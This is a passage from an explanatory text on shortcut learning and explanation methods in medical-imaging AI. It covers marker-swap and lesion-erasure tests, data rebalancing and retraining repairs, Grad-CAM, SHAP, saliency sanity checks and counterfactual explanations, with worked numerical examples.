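Editing an image can change a network's output simply because the image now looks odd, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their edits with random ones. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, and then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers cut the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 on the positive image and raised them by a factor of about a million on the negative one. None of the random swaps lowered the odds on the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds on the negative image as much.

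The newest systems, vision-language models, take an image and a question and answer in words. They need similar tests because they can also reach the right answer by guessing from the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers took questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. When only one of the two images showed the finding, the correct answer changed, and four systems changed about half of their answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed only 15.0% in these cases and 13.6% when the correct answer stayed the same, so its answers evidently depended little on whether the finding was present.

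Swapping the whole image changes everything at once. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the lesion. They used an image-editing program to fill in 219 lesions, including polyps, tumours and abnormalities on chest X-rays, with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

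evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion − share of control images on which it denies the lesion

A model that declines to decide and refers the case is counted as answering "absent". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A perfect model would score 1.

Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right on 83–89% of the images that contained lesions, but reported a lesion on 41–62% of the images from which lesions had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon did best, denying the lesion on roughly 59% of the erased images and 12% of the controls. None of the models reported a lesion on a plain grey image, so the question alone did not produce the false reports. In further tests of three models, neither a warning in the prompt nor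 the highest reasoning setting solved the problem.

However, when specialists examined 36 of the erasures without knowing which images had been edited, they still saw the finding in 16, so some of the models' "errors" were reasonable readings. On the other 20, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). These results are interim, and one specialist reviewed each type of image.

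### Planting a known fault

Most of these tests look for a fault that someone already suspects. To learn whether a method could find an unsuspected fault, researchers can plant one, as they did with the hidden goal in a language model. For example, they might add a small square to most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set, check that the network has learned to use it, and see whether an automatic search separates the X-rays with squares from those without. They could test heat maps the same way, counting how many planted faults each method misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

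The same idea works for checking a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called detectives, that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness, and must pass a test before use. If a sharpness detective can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from its other images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

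A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that someone built a detector for. Planted faults also tend to be simple and local, so a method that finds every planted square might still miss a signal spread across the whole image, such as the one for race.

### Changing the training data

Zech and colleagues suspected that their network had learned to recognise hospitals because pneumonia was much more common at one of them. To test this, they trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every group, and only the split of cases between the hospitals differed.

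| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at those hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network had the lowest score at the training hospitals and the highest in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730), but a hospital shortcut would produce this pattern.

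The experiment also suggests that balancing the training data could repair the network. Developers should expect the score at the training hospitals to fall, and a manager who looked only at that score would reject the better network. After balancing, recognising the hospital no longer helps the network make predictions, but the network may still be able to recognise it. Balancing also corrects only the imbalances that someone has measured.

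In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend avoiding the problem during data collection by having every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while better data had a sizable one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that simply adding more data may not help, and offers free software that checks large collections and suggests which images a person should review before training starts.

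Developers can also create the missing examples. Gurram and colleagues retrained a small open model on images with erased lesions, images with control edits and images without lesions. In their main test, the original model reported 42.0% of the erased lesions as present, compared with 9.6% for the retrained model, MedScope-4B. Accuracy on images with lesions rose from 75.8% to 84.9%.

The repair improved MedScope-4B on edited images like those used to repair it, but not on unedited images, which are the kind doctors use. The researchers tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. The gap was 0.24 for both MedScope-4B and the original model.

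### Reweighting groups of patients

When developers cannot collect new data, they can give some existing patients more weight in training. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with collapsed lungs in a training set have chest drains and 20 do not. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the 80 have more influence on the network. Counting each of the 20 four times gives both groups equal influence. GroupDRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more to whichever group has the highest error.

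Both approaches need a label for every patient's group. Other methods avoid this by first training an ordinary network, then training a second one that gives extra weight to the patients the first misclassified. These methods generally work less well than those that use group labels, and some of the misclassified patients may have the wrong diagnosis on record.

Yang and colleagues tested reweighting and other repairs on chest X-rays from Boston. Their ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and an adversarial method could each close that gap with a similar AUROC. The adversarial method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's activations, and adjusts the first until those predictions fail.

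The repairs had drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. Among networks that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in how well their estimated probabilities matched the real frequencies. A doctor might then be able to trust an estimate of "10% risk" for one group but not for another.

### Retraining only the last layer

The repair that needs the least computation leaves most of the network unchanged. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the proper features too, but gives the wrong ones too much weight. They keep the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. On standard tests, this matched or beat methods that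 need much more computation.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck on the skin nearby, and none of the cancers did. The researchers pasted patches into some photographs of cancers to create the missing group. They then retrained the last layer on 240 images, with equal numbers of harmless lesions with patches, harmless lesions without patches, cancers with patches and cancers without patches.

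| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

After retraining, the network found many more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Some of the gain may be due to the higher share of cancers in the retraining images (half, against 12% of the original training images), which would make the new last layer classify more lesions as cancerous even if the network had never learned a shortcut. A pasted patch made almost no difference to how often the network recognised a cancer before the repair, but changed that rate by 13 percentage points afterwards, possibly because the network could now distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

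Le and colleagues also examined individual units. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the retrained last layer could keep the first kind and ignore the second. But others responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when one was present. The last layer can only change the weight given to such a unit, so removing its response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion would require changing earlier layers.

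Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tune a "teacher" network on a small set of suitable images and use its intermediate layers to guide a "student" network that trains on a large dataset with a planted shortcut. The students did better than networks with ordinary training or several standard repairs. By contrast, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports only modest gains on chest X-rays from a method that leaves the network's parameters unchanged and weakens the influence of shortcut regions when the network processes an image.

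### Taking a repaired network to another hospital

A programmer who corrects the dosing program can install the same correction in every hospital that uses it, but a repair to a network may not work in other hospitals because it depends partly on the patients and machines in the data used for the repair.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They then tested the networks on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and patients were grouped by age, the networks with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston also had the smallest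 gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. When the task was detecting collapsed lungs and patients were grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

One network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly called sick men and sick women normal at almost the same rate when tested on Californian patients. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. A developer in California could not have found this difference by retesting on local patients.

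Networks whose activations contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps at other hospitals on average, so choosing the network with the smallest gap where it was trained was not the best policy. The adversarial repair, which removes demographic information, transferred best of the six methods. This fits the idea that a repair transfers better when it removes the shortcut than when it only evens out the errors. But the study concerned demographic shortcuts, and shortcuts based on hospital markers or chest drains could behave differently.

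There is less evidence for vision-language models, and it is newer. On outside datasets held back for a final test, Gurram and colleagues found that MedScope-4B reported only 8.3% of erased lesions, against 31.5–42.3% for three commercial models. But it was right on only 47.6% of the images with lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers then trained another version with unedited images added. On colonoscopy videos from a hospital that had supplied no training data, this version reached a gap of 0.61 between frames with and without polyps, better than two of the three commercial models. On the outside datasets, however, it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, so the new training had undone part of the earlier repair.

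## Methods that score which inputs mattered

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to one output. Swapping a marker or erasing a lesion tests one suspicion at a time, but attribution scores could in principle show a doctor that a network relies on a marker the doctor hadn't suspected. For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan, and Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to compute it. For patient records, a popular method is SHAP, which assigns part of the estimated risk to each finding. Both methods produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate program computes after the network is trained.

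### Grad-CAM step by step

The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, known as feature maps, one for each filter. Each cell holds the filter's activation for one area of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a DenseNet-121 on X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, for which this layer produces 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM turns them into one heat map for a chosen finding:

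1. For every cell, compute the gradient of the finding's score, meaning how fast the score would change if the activation in that cell rose slightly. (The score is the total before the sigmoid curve.)
2. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative sums with zero.
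5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells.

Take an invented network with two feature maps of four cells, whose average gradients are 0.5 and −0.25:

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

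The right half of the image counted against the finding, but the heat map leaves it blank, as if it had played no part.

The map is coarse because each of its 100 cells covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging the grid smooths the blocks without adding detail. A chest drain that crosses a collapsed lung falls in the same cells as the lung, so the map cannot show which of the two the network used. A later version, Grad-CAM++, weights each position separately and gives sharper boundaries.

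In a DenseNet-121, the weighted sums add up exactly to the finding's score, apart from a constant. In the example, they add up to 1.5. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map rearranges the evidence already in the score, so a doctor should not treat it as a second opinion.

### Dividing a risk among findings

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The credit for input i, its Shapley value, is

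φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the model's output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

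Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 10% when lactate and blood pressure are both normal, 20% when only one is abnormal, and 50% when both are abnormal, as they are in this patient.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate first | 10 points | 30 points |
| Blood pressure first | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average | 20 points | 20 points |

The credits add up to 40 points, the gap between 10% and 50%. Bringing this patient's lactate back to normal would lower the estimate by 30 points, and raising it in a healthy person would add 10. Lactate's credit of 20 points is the average of these two effects, so it does not give the size of either one.

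Forty-six findings can form about 70 trillion sets, so software usually samples some of them or uses approximations suited to the type of model.

### Baselines and correlated tests

A network needs a number for every input, so it cannot compute a risk with the blood pressure left out. SHAP fills the gap with values from a baseline, which may be one reference patient or a group of real ones. The same patient and model can then produce different credits:

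| Baseline | Baseline risk | Lactate | Blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both normal | 10% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Half the patients have both normal, half both abnormal | 30% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Normal lactate, low blood pressure | 20% | 30 points | 0 points |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. In the last row, low blood pressure gets no credit, even though it raises the estimate, because the reference patient has it too.

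Correlated tests cause a further problem. Bicarbonate in the blood tends to fall when lactate rises. Suppose that half the patients in a dataset have both abnormalities and half have neither, and that a model uses only lactate, giving 50% if it is raised and 10% if not. The average estimate is 30%. For a patient with both abnormalities, one version of SHAP fills in a missing lactate value from any random patient, and gives lactate 20 points and bicarbonate 0. Another version draws only on patients who match the values revealed so far. Since every patient with low bicarbonate also has raised lactate, revealing either value first raises the estimate to 50%. Each test therefore gets 10 points, even though the model does not use bicarbonate.

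*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found this fault in the matching version. The random version avoids it, but gives the model combinations that no patient in the data had, such as raised lactate with normal bicarbonate. Models that give the same outputs for every real patient can give different outputs for such combinations, as the three networks with different weights for fluid and marker do.

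Integrated gradients, a popular method, scores the pixels in an image by moving from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real one in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. A pixel that is also black in the X-ray therefore scores zero, even if the network relies on it. This is a problem when explaining a diagnosis of collapsed lung, because the escaped air looks dark.

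### Scrambling the network

A faithful explanation should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. Maps made from plain gradients or with Grad-CAM changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels but discards negative ones, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps.

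The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down, but a person looking at the picture would probably still have accepted it as an explanation.

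Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the weight test on eight methods using chest X-rays (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, 2020). Five methods failed for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. Guided backpropagation also passed for both, possibly because the study used a different pass mark. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient did.

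They also trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps for collapsed lungs on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The eight methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, so a low score doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

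Many medical papers present a saliency map as if it located the disease. Arun and colleagues measured how well the highest-scoring pixels matched areas that experts had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the location | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight saliency methods | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| Average of the marked areas, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
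| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, only XRAI beat the average area, which ignores the patient's X-ray. XRAI was also the best method for collapsed lungs, but it failed the weight test for both conditions.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines and another marked the most representative point of each finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the radiologists' point, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the networks had an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point was on the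 device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM did outline two findings, consolidation and partial lung collapse, better than the radiologists.

Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues report that, across 520 findings from the same collection, the hottest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

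These comparisons measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. If a network detects collapsed lungs by their drains, a faithful map should highlight the drain and do badly on this test. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the map could cause a poor result. When developers train a network so that its maps highlight the right area, the improvement is not evidence that the maps are more faithful, as *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues in its title.

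### Removing what the map highlights

A more direct test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, applied this test to three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The study replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average value in 100 steps and averaged the drop in estimated probability. It also measured each map's overlap with pathologists' outlines by dividing the area inside both by the area inside either. The overlap figures below are for the most accurate network. LIME, one of the methods, hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

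| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average drop in probability | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, but SHAP did best on faithfulness, because removing the pixels it ranked highest changed the output most. Someone who chose a method by how sensible its maps looked would therefore not have chosen SHAP.

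LIME had trouble with images that contained only tumour, because hiding one region left plenty of tumour visible elsewhere. The same can happen with patient records. Suppose either abnormal lactate or low blood pressure is enough to raise the predicted risk from 10% to 50%. For a patient who had both, removing just one would leave the prediction at 50%, although SHAP would still assign 20 percentage points to each.

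*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that the results of removal tests depend on how many pixels the tester removes at once and what replaces them. A model's output may also change only because the edited image looks odd. Vision transformers can exclude a region entirely, which avoids the problem, but researchers in medical imaging rarely use this option.

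Networks that analyse whole pathology slides often calculate an attention weight for each small piece of tissue, which provides a built-in heat map. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) says researchers have barely investigated whether these maps are valid. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used artificial tasks with known items that supported the right answer and others that counted against it. On one task, a standard network's attention weights scored 86.8 out of 100 for identifying supporting items, but only 53.1 when the test included opposing items as well. A network trained with a second set of weights for opposing evidence scored 89.7 on the test that included both.

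These methods appear less reliable for vision-language models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heat maps for chest X-rays. Two compared the maps with areas radiologists had marked, and the third covered 256 small patches one at a time to see whether the highlighted ones affected the answer. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing attribution methods and found none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, both commonly used for classifiers, did poorly.

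### How much the methods disagree

Two methods can produce considerably different maps for the same output. Costa da Silva measured the overlap between maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. When two maps highlight equal areas, this is the fraction of each highlighted area that they share. The least similar pair, Grad-CAM and a version of LIME that uses square regions, scored 0.52, and the most similar, Grad-CAM++ and the averaged LIME, scored 0.71. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored only 0.62, despite their common origin.

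Costa da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that different methods are converging on tissue that matters to the network. That may be so, but two unrelated maps that each covered half of the image would score about 0.5 by chance.

Chapagai and colleagues found larger disagreements on chest X-rays. For each map, they calculated how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest, then checked whether the methods ranked the outputs similarly. For the DenseNet-121, the correlation between Grad-CAM and SHAP was 0.66–0.79, depending on the hospital, but LIME's correlation with either was only 0.06–0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated moderately (0.51–0.62), and Grad-CAM correlated weakly with both (0.08–0.22).

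Some disagreement is inevitable because the methods define importance differently. In the lactate example, 10, 20 and 30 points are all defensible answers. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) warns radiologists not to resolve a disagreement by picking the map that fits their own impression, since this defeats the purpose of checking the model.

### An impossibility theorem

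Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of these failures are not specific to a particular network or dataset. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve.

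The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes values some distance from the patient's, and that the model could behave in many different ways on inputs away from the patient's. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

Three invented models that use only lactate illustrate the result. The patient's lactate is 3, and the baseline patient's is 1.

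| Model | Risk at 1 | Risk at 2 | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 | Credit for lactate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Falling after 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Flat after 2 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

Completeness requires the credit to be 20 percentage points in every case, because it must equal 50% minus 30%. But a slightly lower lactate would lower the first estimate, raise the second and leave the third unchanged. The proof shows more generally that, however a model behaves near the patient's values, someone can change its behaviour further away to give the input any score they want.

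Suppose a user wants to know whether the estimate rises or falls with lactate near this patient, and decides by looking at the score. Over all the models that the theorem allows, the worst-case results satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to someone who wants to know whether a marker on an X-ray affects the output at all. A score of zero does not guarantee that the network ignores the marker.

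The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and trained networks might behave better than that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them from patients, and checked the scores against the networks' behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but the test treated single pixels as inputs, and doctors care more about whole regions.

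The theorem does not rule out several approaches. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it depends only on how the model behaves for inputs almost identical to the patient's. In a linear model, changing an input by a given amount has the same effect for every patient, so most attribution methods work. Users can also change the input and run the model again instead of relying on scores. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works best when someone already suspects a particular part of the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

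### Faults that nobody suspects

In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. They planted misleading signals in training images and confirmed that the networks used them. Attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the signal was something like a blurred background. Some attribution maps also suggested that a network was using a signal when it was not.

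In daily use, a doctor has a narrower question, which is whether this particular output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help, using X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Their two networks, trained on NIH images, raised many false alarms: between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were absent according to the reference labels. For each map the researchers calculated

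enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If wrong outputs came from features outside the chest, their maps should have had lower enrichment. At the NIH, enrichment separated correct reports from false ones with an AUROC of 0.48 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.52 for the transformer, which is about chance. Each network's confidence, measured by how far its estimate was above the threshold, reached 0.65 and 0.66 respectively. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based check set up at the NIH improved its AUROC by at most about 0.01 at any hospital, even allowing for statistical uncertainty.

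In Hanoi, the added information made the check for the DenseNet-121 worse because the relationship learned at the NIH was reversed there. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's reports were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%.

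Most false alarms probably come from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights a plausible area whether the alarm is true or false. But enrichment is a crude summary, and a radiologist looking at the whole map might notice more.

### The case for using the maps

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these results and still use the maps to catch gross errors, which is easier than certifying a correct answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* argues that a network that gives the right answer while focusing on the wrong part of an image should raise immediate concern, however accurate it is. If a map highlights a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a developer has good reason to swap the marker and run the network again. The weight tests support this use of Grad-CAM, since its maps depend on what the network has learned. But a map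 that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a chest drain, for example, can lie there too.

Maps can also locate some findings with little extra work. The hottest point of the DenseNet-121's maps fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. When the goal is to locate a finding, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do so. Experts have to mark the disease on thousands of images to train such a network, whereas Grad-CAM needs only a diagnosis for each image and takes a fraction of a second.

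## What-if explanations

A what-if explanation, or counterfactual explanation, describes the input closest to the original that would have changed the network's output. For a patient record, this may be a sentence such as "the alarm would have stayed silent if lactate had been 2.9". For a scan, it is usually a second image in which, for example, an enlarged heart has shrunk. A heat map can show a doctor which part of a scan affected the output, but not how that part would have to look for the output to change.

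### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a calculation. Unlike training, their search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts one person's data to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, x′ is the changed record, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and y′ is the output that the user asks about. The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the output reaches the target. The second is the distance between the two records. The program raises λ, the weight on the loss, until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

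d(x, x′) = Σ over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when the input varies widely. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

One test used a small network trained to estimate diabetes risk from eight variables. The aim was to find what would give each woman a score of 0.5. One woman, for example, would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level after two hours had been 154.3.

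A useful answer has to change the output, stay close to the original, alter few inputs and describe a possible patient. The first three requirements follow fairly directly from the formula, but the fourth does not. When Wachter and colleagues ran the search on a model that predicts law students' grades, the search gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. With a poorly scaled distance, it also gave one student a grade-point average of 8.4. They fixed these faults by rescaling the distance and running the search separately for each permitted value of race.

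### One patient, several answers

Take an invented alarm that estimates the risk of death from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.04 × (age − 50)

The sigmoid curve turns the log-odds into a risk. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50%, so an alarm set at 30% sounds. If the lactate were 2.9, the log-odds would be −0.88 and the risk 29%, so the alarm would not sound. The risk would be exactly the same if the lactate were still 4 but the patient were 48.

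The nearest answer depends on how much the other patients in the data vary, and on the formula for distance:

| Distance | MAD of lactate | MAD of age | Nearest lactate | Nearest age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute changes, intensive care unit | 1.1 | 11 | 2.9 | 70 |
| Absolute changes, general ward | 0.4 | 11 | 4 | 48 |
| Squared changes, intensive care unit | 1.1 | 11 | 3.1 | 65.6 |

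In intensive care, the change in lactate has a distance of 1 and the change in age has a distance of 2. Lactate varies less on the ward, so the same change in lactate has a distance of 2.75 there, and the change in age is the smaller one. All three answers are correct, as are countless combinations of changes in age and lactate, because two years of age affect this model's output as much as 0.1 of lactate.

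Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several answers. Someone who sees only one, in which age stays the same, might conclude that age played no part. Similarly, in a search for discrimination, a nearest change that includes a person's race shows that the output depends on race, but finding one that leaves race alone doesn't rule this out.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods can return considerably different answers, and that no method is best overall because the requirements conflict. For example, the nearest record may be an unlikely one. One remedy is to run several methods, discard every answer that another beats across the criteria, and pick the remaining one that comes closest to an ideal score on all of them. Someone still has to choose the criteria.

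### Changing the output and helping the patient

A doctor is unlikely to mistake the answer about age for advice, because no patient can become 48 again. The answer about lactate is riskier because it sounds like a reason to lower the patient's lactate. It shows only that the alarm would not have gone off for a patient with a lower value.

To find out what would help the patient, someone needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what affects what. Here is an invented one:

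- shock = severity of infection − units of treatment
- lactate = 1 + shock
- log-odds of death at age 70 = −2.4 + 0.8 × shock

Shock, in which the organs receive too little blood, raises both lactate and the risk of death. Lactate itself does no harm in this model. The alarm's estimates are still exactly right for 70-year-olds, because lactate indicates how severe a patient's shock is.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for working out what would have happened to a particular person under different conditions. Suppose the patient with a lactate of 4 has had one unit of treatment, and the doctor wants to know about three:

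1. Infer the background. A lactate of 4 means a shock of 3, so after one unit of treatment the severity of the infection must be 4.
2. Change the cause. Set treatment to 3 and leave severity at 4.
3. Predict the result. Shock falls to 1, lactate to 2 and the risk of death to 17%.

A machine that filtered lactate out of the blood would also silence the alarm, but shock would remain at 3 and the risk at 50%.

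The gap can be even wider when the model's inputs include treatment. Suppose doctors give no treatment when severity is 2 and one unit when it is 4. A second model takes only the patient's age and whether the patient was treated as inputs. Among 70-year-olds, untreated patients have a shock of 2 and treated patients a shock of 3, so the model correctly learns risks of 31% and 50%.

| | Second model | Pearl's three steps |
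| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated patient | 50% | 50% |
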